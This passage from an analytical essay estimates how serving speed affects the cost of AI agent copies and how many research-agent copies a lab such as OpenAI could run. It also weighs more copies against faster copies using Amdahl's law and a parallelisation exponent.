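The chip costs about $1.50 an hour in every row, and the cost per token rises because the chip processes fewer tokens in that hour. The costs per token are so low that they must include the tokens that the agents read, most of which come from the cache. Eleven agents writing 82 tokens per second each would write only about 900 tokens per second in total. These costs shouldn't be compared with the price of output tokens, but comparing them with each other shows how speed affects cost. A copy that writes 2.5 times as fast costs 3.9 times as much per token.

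The cost per token also rises more steeply as the speed increases. Going from 82 to 145 tokens per second makes the copy 77% faster and raises the cost 2.2-fold. Going from 145 to 208 makes it only another 43% faster and raises the cost 1.8-fold.

Steinhardt's analysis suggested that speed would be much cheaper. If a provider spreads the work over so many GPUs that each does useful arithmetic only 1/k of the time, the cost per token rises k-fold but the model runs k² times as fast. A copy 2.5 times as fast would cost only 1.6 times as much per token. But this rule holds only until communication delays become important, and Steinhardt set them aside for most of the analysis. Erdil's calculation shows that these delays are the main reason providers do not serve large models much faster.

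The prices customers pay for speed follow a different curve. OpenAI charges twice the Standard price for Fast mode, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic originally charged six times the normal price for a similar speed-up of Claude Opus 4.6, and by May the fast version was only about 1.75 times as fast as the standard one. OpenAI did not give a price when it previewed Ultrafast.

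OpenAI's premium for Fast mode is smaller than the increase in cost on the MI355X, perhaps because OpenAI has hardware that handles high speeds better or accepts a lower margin. The premium is therefore a poor guide to what extra speed would cost a lab that runs its own model. Whether a faster copy is worth that cost depends on how much the lab would gain from running more copies instead.

The fastest hardware also requires a large initial investment. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that serving DeepSeek V4 Pro to 256 users at once, each with up to a million tokens of context, would take about 40 Cerebras systems. These would cost over $20 million and draw about a megawatt of power.

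### Comparing a copy's pace with a person's

A person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word, according to Steinhardt. That is about 5.3 tokens per second, so GPT-5.6 Sol writes ten times as fast as a person reads in Standard mode and 140 times as fast in Ultrafast mode. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces about 0.9 tokens per second, so Sol is 60 times as fast in Standard mode and over 800 times as fast in Ultrafast mode.

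Neither comparison measures how fast a copy does research. Researchers spend much of their time thinking, which is hard to convert into tokens because a person can reject a bad idea without putting the reason into words. A model has to write out most of its reasoning, which is lengthy, and some of it is repetitive or leads nowhere. Comparing a copy's output with human typing speed therefore probably makes it look much faster at research than it is.

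A better method is to compare how long a copy and a person take to finish the same task. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 179,300 tokens in the example research task used earlier to price an hour of work. If a person would need three hours for the task, a copy would match their pace by writing 17 tokens per second. If a person would need 30 hours, it would match their pace at 1.7 tokens per second. The next table assumes that Sol would need as many tokens as Opus 4.7, and counts only the time Sol spends writing.

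| Mode of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tokens per second | Time to write 179,300 tokens | Pace if a person needs 3 hours | Pace if a person needs 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54 | 55 minutes | 3 times human | 33 times human |
| Fast | 134 | 22 minutes | 8 times human | 81 times human |
| Ultrafast | 750 | 4 minutes | 45 times human | 450 times human |

The tenfold uncertainty about human working time matters almost as much as the choice between Standard and Ultrafast. Failures add more uncertainty. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and starts a new attempt only after the last one fails, it needs 2.2 attempts on average, so its pace falls by more than half. Running attempts in parallel avoids most of this delay but costs more, because some attempts turn out to be unnecessary.

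These figures compare an hour of a copy's work with an hour of a person's. Because a copy can work around the clock, over a full year its advantage is about 4.4 times larger. Even at human pace, a copy could finish in under three months what takes a person a year.

A model's pace depends as much on tokens per task as on tokens per second. At equal serial speed, GPT-5.2 would finish the FrontierMath problems in about a ninth of the time o4-mini would take, because it generates fewer tokens. Longer reasoning would likewise slow a new model, even one running on better chips.

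For very long reasoning, serial speed can determine whether one copy can finish in a reasonable time. Anthropic's attack on the weakened version of AES took a billion output tokens. A single copy writing 54 tokens per second would need about seven months, compared with 15 days at 750 tokens per second. To finish sooner, a laboratory would have to find parts of the problem that several copies could work on separately.

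Copies have a much larger advantage in reading, because the chips process all the tokens of a prompt together. A person reading at Steinhardt's rate would need 42 minutes for a 10,000-word paper. Even if a copy took five seconds to process the paper and begin its answer, it would be 500 times as fast. But it may then have to write many tokens to work out what the paper implies, which it does at its ordinary serial speed.

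### Waiting for tools and experiments

An agent also has to wait for programs to run and files to load, and faster token generation doesn't shorten those waits. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science, gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a task. If writing takes up a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

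times as fast. With f = 0.5, even infinitely fast writing would only halve the total time.

Cerebras compared how long GPT-5.6 Sol took to finish the same work in Standard and Ultrafast modes. Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast on a sample from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal and engineering documents, and 6.9 times as fast on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. Both speedups are at most about half the advertised 14-fold increase in writing speed.

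If writing became 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that writing originally took up 88% of the time on the professional tasks and 92% on the exam questions. Infinitely fast writing would then make the professional tasks about 9 times as fast and the exam questions about 13 times as fast. These are rough estimates, because Cerebras was testing its own product and 14-fold is the maximum speed-up, not the average.

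Some of the remaining time may be spent waiting for the first token of each reply. An agent has to wait at every step, and its replies are usually short. In the sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the median reply was only 444 tokens. Sol would write that many in 8.3 seconds in Standard mode and 0.6 seconds in Ultrafast mode. If the first token took one second to arrive in both modes, Ultrafast would complete the step only 5.8 times as fast as Standard.

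Quilici and colleagues give 0.2 to 5 seconds as the normal range of this delay for the slower replies of production systems that serve agents. With a 5-second delay, Ultrafast would complete the same step only 2.4 times as fast as Standard. Providers therefore have to shorten both the wait for the first token and the time between tokens to make agents much faster.

When research involves experiments, writing usually takes a much smaller share of the time. The table shows how much faster the whole task becomes for different values of that share.

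| Share of original time spent writing | Writing 2.5 times as fast | Writing 14 times as fast | Writing takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 times | 6.1 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.06 times | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |

The copy that spends ten minutes writing a training script and then waits six hours for the training run is writing for less than 3% of the cycle. Making it 14 times as fast would save about nine minutes out of more than six hours, and the length of the training run would still determine how many cycles fit into a week.

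OpenAI expects larger gains for its own researchers. They often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning, and the company expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds within a working day. If one round used to take a 12-hour night, fitting three into eight hours would require the work to go 4.5 times as fast. With writing 14 times as fast, this is possible under Amdahl's law only if writing took up at least 84% of the night. That share is plausible if the experiments mostly involve running Sol itself, for instance to test it on a set of questions, but implausible if they involve training new models.

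An agent can do other work while it waits. In 44% of the sessions in the SemiAnalysis dataset, the main agent started subagents, which can work in parallel. Amdahl's law then applies to the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, not to all the tokens the agents write. A copy waiting for a six-hour training run could analyse earlier results or start a second project. It would get more done in a day, but its next decision on the first project would still wait for the run to finish.

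## Counting the copies a lab's chips can run

The number of copies a lab can run is its total throughput divided by the speed of each copy. Labs don't publish their throughput, so outsiders estimate it from how much arithmetic the chips can do, how many tokens the lab serves, or benchmarks of how many agents a given amount of hardware can handle. The estimates below use all three methods for OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025.

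They assume that each copy writes 20 tokens per second, less than half the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is slightly more than the 17 tokens per second a copy would need to match a person's speed on the research task priced earlier, if the person takes three hours.

### How many chips the laboratories have

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.743 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Of the five leading American developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity over several years. The last column below shows its estimated computing power divided by its electrical capacity.

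| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The DeepMind figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't reveal how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

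OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which left about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 950 megawatts, for inference. Nearly all of this served customers, so the counts below show how many copies OpenAI could have run if it had used those chips for automated AI researchers instead.

Epoch AI has not published a comparable figure for the end of 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If its computing power quadruples again, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it will have about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and every count below will be at least four times as large.

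### Dividing arithmetic capacity

The oldest method compares the calculations the chips can do with the calculations a copy needs:

copies = (chips × peak speed × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into useful work, and it is low during decode because memory is the limit.

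An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations per second, so OpenAI's inference chips could do about 1.7 × 10²¹. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that GPT-5 used between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, and that utilisation was between 5% and 30%. With 100 billion parameters and 10% utilisation, the chips could generate about 870 million tokens per second, enough for 44 million copies.

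This count is too high for agents, because it includes only the tokens they write. In the worked example, an agent read about 6.6 new input tokens for each token it wrote. Chips process input much more efficiently than they generate output. They reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed on work limited by arithmetic in the benchmark runs that Epoch AI used to calibrate its model. At that rate, the new input takes up about as much capacity as the output, and the count falls to 22 million.

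Raising decode utilisation from 5% to 30% increases this estimate from 14 million to 32 million copies. Model size matters more. A model with 50 billion active parameters would allow 43 million copies, and one with 300 billion would allow 7 million.

This method's weakness is that it uses a single number, utilisation, to account for all the effects of memory. The formula has no term for the length of an agent's history, although a copy with a longer history needs more memory and more time to read its cache.

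### Dividing daily tokens

Another method is to divide the number of tokens a lab produces in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day. Epoch AI used it in 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI produced a day in two ways. The first was based on its chips. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the time, which could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for outside developers, comes to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

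The number of tokens that equals a person's workday is far less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour that a person would have needed. At that rate, the same 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

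An older approach divides the lab's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If the brain does 10¹⁵ calculations per second, OpenAI's chips matched about 100,000 people, one-seventieth of Epoch AI's median. The brain figure is a rough guess, and a language model may not need as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. Figures for tokens per task at least come from observing models.

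By the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.8 times as many chips for inference as Epoch AI had assumed. Scaling up Epoch AI's estimates to match gives 35 trillion tokens a day and 13 million digital workers. A copy that writes 20 tokens per second around the clock produces 1.7 million tokens a day, so 35 trillion tokens is the daily output of 20 million such copies.

This is very close to the 22 million obtained by dividing arithmetic capacity. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI derived the token count partly from OpenAI's chips, using the same guesses about model size and utilisation. The count of ChatGPT messages is separate evidence, although it depends on an assumed message length.

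Both numbers in the division also have to count the same kind of token. By the earlier calculation, an agent needs roughly 140 million tokens to replace a workday but writes only about 1 million of them. Dividing 35 trillion by 140 million gives 250,000 workers, which is much too low because most of the 140 million are cache reads, which take little compute, while the 35 trillion are mostly tokens that models wrote. Dividing by 1 million instead gives 35 million workers, which is too high because it ignores the capacity that agents use to take in new input.

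### Measuring agents per megawatt

A benchmark can replace several of these guesses with a measurement. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions of up to 200 turns on real hardware. The test adds agents until the system can no longer meet a target speed, then searches for the highest number of agents the system can sustain. In the slowest tier, at least 75% of requests must run at 20 tokens per second or faster, and for 95% of requests the answer must begin within 10 seconds.

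The first round used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, sustained 91,507 agents per megawatt in the slowest tier. That was roughly 20 times as many as Nvidia's older H200, while AMD's MI355X sustained 3,551. The gaps partly reflect tuning, since Nvidia submitted its own configuration for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and MI355X.

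The GB300 result is plausible. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, the result is equivalent to about 6,600 agents per rack. Epoch AI calculated that the world's 48,000 Blackwell racks could generate 6 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a somewhat smaller model, when each request has 25,000 tokens of input. At 20 tokens per second per agent, that would be 6,250 agents per rack.

Multiplying 91,507 agents per megawatt by OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts gives 174 million agents, far more than OpenAI could run. The benchmark counts only the power that processors and their memory draw, but a data centre also powers other computers, networks and cooling. OpenAI's fleet included older chips, its best models are probably larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and research agents tend to have longer histories than the benchmark's average of 27,000 tokens. The table below corrects for each of these in turn.

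| Correction | Multiply by | Agents remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None: all 1,900 megawatts at the benchmark's rate | | 174 million |
| Half the fleet does inference | 0.5 | 87 million |
| Accelerators draw half of a site's power | 0.5 | 43 million |
| Half of that power runs chips like the H200 | 0.53 | 23 million |
| The model uses 100 billion parameters per token, not 49 billion | 0.49 | 11 million |
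| The average context is 140,000 tokens, not 27,000 | 0.19 | 2.2 million |

The shares for site power and older chips are assumptions, because OpenAI doesn't publish them. Each could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 without changing the overall conclusion much.

The correction for context is larger and harder to estimate. The table uses the median input of the commercial coding sessions mentioned earlier, which exceeds the 131,000-token maximum in AA-AgentPerf. It assumes that an agent with five times as much history uses five times as much of the chips' memory and time. This is roughly right when the cache accounts for most of that use, but too pessimistic when the weights still account for a substantial share or the model compresses its cache well. In Epoch AI's calculation, output falls 12-fold as input grows from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the calculation treats each request as a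 single exchange and assumes the chips process the whole input again. An agent that reuses its cache would lose much less output.

The rival benchmark from Quilici and colleagues covers contexts of up to a million tokens, so it should eventually give a better correction. AA-AgentPerf now reports total throughput against the speed each agent receives, tests newer models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and adds realistic delays for tool calls, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Its throughput figures include cached input tokens, so dividing them by an agent's writing speed would greatly overstate the number of agents.

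### Checking the counts against forecasts and prices

With moderate contexts, all three methods give between 11 and 22 million copies. With the long contexts that research agents need, the benchmark suggests about 2 million. A recent forecast and the prices of OpenAI's own agents both support that figure or a lower one.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, forecast how many AI agents the present build-out of data centres could support. High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck in chip production, so they used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They arrived at tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats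 the 1.9 billion figure as an upper bound.

An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee. Li and Bye estimate that the frontier agents work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, which implies 33 to 167 million agents. The same hardware therefore runs 11 to 57 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on a frontier model. The last two corrections in the table above divide the count by 10.6, just below the bottom of that range. Replacing both with Li and Bye's ratio gives 400,000 to 2 million copies for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

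Prices suggest that even fewer copies could run. OpenAI's research agents used at least $38 of inference for each hour they ran, at API prices. If serving costs 60% of the price, as Epoch AI inferred for Anthropic, running an agent costs about $23 an hour. Half of OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 would then pay for only about 125,000 agents running around the clock.

The mix of tokens in the worked example suggests that these agents write about 40 tokens per second, so the same money might run 250,000 agents at 20 tokens per second. That is still well below 2 million, even though the 2026 budget pays for a larger fleet than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The gap may exist because OpenAI earns a much larger margin on its newest models than Anthropic did in 2025, which would make the true cost per agent lower and the count higher, or because those models use far more than 100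 billion parameters per token.

For agents with long histories on a frontier model, a few hundred thousand to 2 million copies is therefore a more realistic range than the 20 million that the simpler methods give. That is still far more than the combined staff of the leading laboratories, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000 people in 2025, not all of them researchers.

### Model size, speed and the share of chips

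A lab probably would not give all its inference chips to AI researchers, since customers pay for most of them. The next table starts from the 2.2 million copies that half of OpenAI's fleet could run with long contexts. It assumes that the number of copies is proportional to the share of chips and inversely proportional to the model's active parameters and each copy's speed.

| Share of OpenAI's whole fleet | 49 billion parameters, 20 tokens/s | 100 billion, 20 tokens/s | 300 billion, 20 tokens/s | 300 billion, 60 tokens/s |
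|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88,000 | 43,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 880,000 | 430,000 | 140,000 | 48,000 |
| 50% | 4.4 million | 2.2 million | 720,000 | 240,000 |

The same fleet of chips could run 5,000 copies or 4.4 million, depending on choices the lab makes that outsiders can't see. Published counts can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred even when they are based on the same number of chips.

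The last column is optimistic, because tripling the speed of each copy cuts the number of copies to less than a third. The 300-billion-parameter columns may be somewhat pessimistic, because a larger model doesn't necessarily need a larger cache, and the cache accounts for much of the work when histories are long.

These counts include only copies that are actively using the chips. A lab can have many more lines of research open. If each copy writes for ten minutes and then waits six hours for a training run, 37 copies could take turns using the capacity needed for one active copy, although the chips would have to restore each copy's cache when it resumed. Inference is therefore even less likely to limit research that depends on long experiments.

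### How fast inference capacity is growing

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they understate how quickly the number of possible copies is rising. OpenAI's computing power per megawatt rose 1.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, but AA-AgentPerf found a 20-fold difference in agents per megawatt between two generations of Nvidia hardware.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and inter-chip communication as well as their arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales and found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI puts the growth in 8-bit computing power over the same period at 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

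The number of copies of a given model that the world's chips can run grows 4.6-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. A forecast that assumes copies grow only as fast as the chips' arithmetic capacity, 2.6-fold a year, would have them doubling about every nine months. It would be too low by nearly a factor of two after one year and by more than a factor of three after two.

It is unclear whether the faster rate will last. In May, Epoch AI projected growth of only 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length. Memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold, and the slower of the two should limit growth in the long run. Some of the recent gain also came from replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell racks, and manufacturers can't deliver a change like that every year.

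Sales of new chips are growing more slowly than either rate. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Any faster growth in copies would then have to come from chips better suited to inference or from more efficient models.

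For a while, a laboratory can increase its computing power faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the global stock tripled. Most AI chips still serve other users, so the leading laboratories have room to expand this way, but they will have to outbid those users.

Better software adds to these gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from one benchmark that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability 3.2-fold a year. If that rate holds and hardware capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, a laboratory could run about 15 times as many copies of a model with a fixed level of ability each year. The two rates may overlap slightly, since some software gains depend on new hardware. A laboratory that always runs its newest model would gain less. If each year's model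 needs three times as much computing per token as the last, 4.6-fold hardware growth allows only about 50% more copies each year.

### Why a running agent is not an employed researcher

Li and Bye compare their agents with 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, but they say the comparison covers only working hours. An employee's hours include deciding what to do next, noticing that a project has gone wrong and remembering what happened last month. An agent's running time, like OpenAI's agent-workdays, does not measure useful research.

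The conversion from tokens to people also varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would use if their thinking were counted in tokens. An estimate of 13 million digital workers is an average over tasks that models can already do, and does not cover the tasks they can't.

OpenAI would run out of people to supervise the copies long before it ran out of chips. At 20 tokens per second, a copy needs two and a half hours to write the 179,300 tokens in the worked example, so it can attempt nearly ten such tasks a day. If briefing a copy and checking its work takes half an hour per attempt, one researcher can handle 16 attempts in an eight-hour day. That keeps fewer than two copies busy, so two million copies would need 1.2 million supervisors.

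OpenAI's use fits this calculation surprisingly well. In mid-August its research organisation used 24.8 agent-hours per person per day, or about one copy per person running around the clock. Even with 5,000 people, that would be about 5,000 copies, a tiny fraction of what its chips could run. The number of copies would rise sharply if agents could complete week-long projects without help or reliably check one another's work. Until then, more chips would mostly let the same agents run faster or use larger models.

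Copies of one model are also less varied than a group of people. Researchers with different training tend to make different mistakes and have different hunches. A thousand copies with the same weights and similar prompts will often propose the same experiment and overlook the same flaw, so the thousandth copy adds much less than the tenth. Running several different models or giving copies different evidence would help somewhat.

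Employees also get a share of the laboratory's other resources. If OpenAI had run 2.2 million AI researchers at the end of 2025 and divided all its research chips among them, each would have had 0.4 of an H100-equivalent for experiments. By comparison, METR gave each agent in its speedrun study continuous access to 32 GPUs.

In other respects a copy could be worth more than an employee. The lab can create thousands of copies in an afternoon and assign them all to whatever looks most urgent. Epoch AI notes that if millions of digital workers could learn from their work and share what they learned, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Today's agents do little of this. They can leave notes for one another, but what one copy learns usually reaches the others' weights only when the lab trains a new model.

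The huge supply could change how laboratories use agents. Li and Bye calculate that if companies sold only 20% of the computing power in their forecast at current API prices, they would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand could grow faster, or prices could fall. If chips stood idle for lack of customers, a laboratory would give up very little income by using them to run AI researchers, so even agents with a low success rate might be worth running.

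## Choosing between more copies and faster copies

A laboratory can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. If a token cost the same at every speed, 1,000 copies and 500 copies running twice as fast would produce the same number of tokens for the same money. The 500 would usually get more research done, because every chain of dependent steps would take half as long. But faster tokens usually cost more, so the laboratory has to know how much research an extra copy adds before deciding how much to pay for speed.

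### What extra copies can't shorten

Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work from one copy, and 40 of those hours form a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. The project takes at least 40 hours no matter how many copies share the other 60 hours of work. One copy running ten times as fast would finish the whole project in 10 hours.

Amdahl's law applies here too. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science as a whole: if AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole gets done only about 65% faster. Extra copies speed up only the work that splits into independent pieces, while faster copies shorten only the time that copies spend thinking and writing. Neither shortens a week-long training run.

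Extra copies waste some effort even when the work splits perfectly. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied how scheduling affects the cost and completion time of projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. Suppose each approach takes a month to try and has a 10% chance of working. One copy trying them in turn needs ten months and ten attempts on average. Ten copies trying ten at a time need an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 rounds, so they finish in about a month and a half but make about 15 attempts. Fifty copies take just over a month and make about 50 attempts. A single copy running ten times as fast takes one month on average and makes only ten attempts, because it stops as soon as one works.

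Extra copies are more useful when each approach is unlikely to work. If each has a 1% chance of working, ten copies running in parallel make only about 5% more attempts on average than a single copy would before one succeeds, and they finish almost ten times sooner.

### The parallelisation exponent

Economists summarise these losses in one number, the parallelisation exponent λ. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from the economist Jones (1995):

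growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of software, E is research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant. At any given level of A, multiplying effort by N multiplies the rate of progress by N^λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0, adding researchers has no effect on it.

| λ | 10 times the workers | 50 times the workers | 1,000 times the workers |
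|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times the progress | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 4.8 times | 16 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 8.6 times | 45 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50 times | 1,000 times |

At λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is worth about the same as making the original workers five times as fast.

Published values of λ for AI research are mostly judgements. In one online exchange, a forecaster who models takeoff gave a median of 0.4 and said a colleague thought some evidence supported values as low as 0.2. A second forecaster found both numbers hard to believe over a wide range of workforce sizes. At 0.4, a laboratory with 1,000 average researchers would do no better than one average researcher running 16 times as fast, and at 0.2, no better than one running four times as fast. But 0.4 also implies that 1,000 researchers achieve 2.5 times as much as 100, which the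 second forecaster found reasonable before settling on about 0.55 for the numbers of workers that matter in practice. Elsewhere, one writer called 0.4 roughly the harshest penalty they had heard of and thought it came from studies of software engineering.

These guesses are easier to reconcile if λ falls as the workforce grows. In the example with a 10% chance per approach, ten copies cut the time 6.5-fold, which corresponds to a λ of 0.81. Fifty copies cut it tenfold, which corresponds to a λ of 0.59, and adding more copies would not reduce the time further.

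The two forecasters also came to suspect that they meant different things by λ. One used it to compare extra workers with faster workers, while the other also included the effect of computing shortages, which hold back any larger workforce. A laboratory choosing between copies and speed needs the first estimate. If extra researchers add little because they are waiting for chips to run experiments, faster researchers will wait for the same chips. A low λ estimated from the growth of research staff can therefore make speed look more valuable than it is.

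### The break-even price of speed

Assume that progress is proportional to the speed of each copy times the number of copies to the power λ. If a faster mode multiplies speed by s and the price per token by q, each copy costs sq times as much to run. On a fixed budget the number of copies falls by a factor of sq, and progress changes by a factor of

s / (sq)^λ

This is greater than 1, so speed pays, when

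λ < ln s / ln(sq)

For OpenAI's Fast mode, s is 2.5 and q is 2. The budget for 1,000 standard copies pays for 200 fast ones, and the break-even λ is ln 2.5 / ln 5, or about 0.57. If λ is 0.4, the 200 fast copies make 31% more progress than the 1,000 standard ones. If it is 0.55, they make 3% more, and if it is 0.7, they make 19% less. Fast mode is therefore better under most of the guesses above, but the choice hardly matters at the top of their range.

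The result depends heavily on the premium for speed. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the fast price from $30 to $10 per million input tokens and from $150 to $50 per million output tokens. If the standard price stayed the same, the premium fell from six times the standard price to twice. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

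The table below uses advertised maximum speeds except in the second row. The last row assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra gains as much speed from Ultrafast as GPT-6 Astra does.

| Mode | Speed (s) | Price per token (q) | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast, as advertised | 2.5 | 6 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast, as measured by May | 1.75 | 6 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | 2.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
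| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 8 | 6 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, until February 2027 | 8 | 3 | 0.65 |

By the same rule, a copy that runs s times as fast is worth at most s^((1 − λ)/λ) times the standard price. For a copy that runs 2.5 times as fast, this limit is about four times the standard price if λ is 0.4 and about twice if λ is 0.55.

Waiting for cheaper tokens is rarely worthwhile by this measure. OpenAI takes 40% off some background requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours for each. An agent that sent 30 steps as separate requests could take ten days to finish a task that would otherwise take an hour. Even though the discount would let the laboratory run more copies, it would benefit only if λ were above about 0.9.

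A laboratory that runs its own model should use its own costs instead of these prices, and its best choice may then depend less on λ. On the idealised rack of 72 chips described earlier, reducing the number of copies from 1,740 to 870 doubles each copy's speed without raising the cost per token, so it is worthwhile whenever λ is below 1. Reducing the number further to 100 makes each copy only 42% faster, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.16. For any λ between about a third and 1, the best number of copies on that rack is 870.

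### When the work does not speed up with the tokens

The break-even rule assumes that a copy generating tokens 2.5 times as fast also finishes its work 2.5 times as fast. If the work speeds up only w-fold, w replaces s in the rule. A copy uses no tokens while it waits, so its cost per hour rises by a factor of wq. The next table applies this to a mode with the speed and price of OpenAI's Fast mode.

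| Share of the original time spent writing | Speed-up of the work (w) | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.08 |

Faster tokens are worth paying for when a copy spends most of its time working on a proof or a design. If a copy mostly waits for training runs, the laboratory should spend the money on more copies or more experiments instead, at almost any plausible λ.

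Even on professional tasks, Ultrafast's speedup is well below its 14-fold gain in token speed. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports a 5.6-fold gain on these tasks. If Ultrafast cost six times the Standard price, the break-even λ would be 0.60 for the 14-fold gain and 0.49 for the 5.6-fold gain.

The premium for the faster mode also applies to input tokens, although Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the mode mainly increases output tokens per second and does little to shorten the wait for the first token. In the worked example of a research task, input made up about 70% of the token bill. Switching modes partway through a session costs extra because Anthropic charges the full uncached price for the whole history. For an agent on Opus 4.8 with 300,000 tokens of context, that comes to $3.

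Providers discourage customers from buying speed for large numbers of agents. Anthropic recommended standard mode for long autonomous runs when it launched fast mode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against fast mode for large asynchronous jobs. If performance is suffering and a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may move some requests back to Standard. A laboratory with its own chips sets its own limits, but would still have to reserve enough hardware for the fast copies.

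The rule also assumes that λ stays constant while the number of copies changes fivefold, that fast and slow copies need the same number of tokens for a task, and that experiment compute is not already the limit. It assumes every copy runs at the same speed too, which a laboratory has no reason to require. Cerebras suggests using Ultrafast for the problems that matter most and Standard for routine work in parallel. If 10% of a project's tokens lie on its longest chain of dependent steps, running only those in Fast mode raises the token bill by 10%. It could shorten the project by up to 60%, as long as the other work finishes in time. However, research plans change, so the laboratory may not know in advance which steps are on that chain.

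### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

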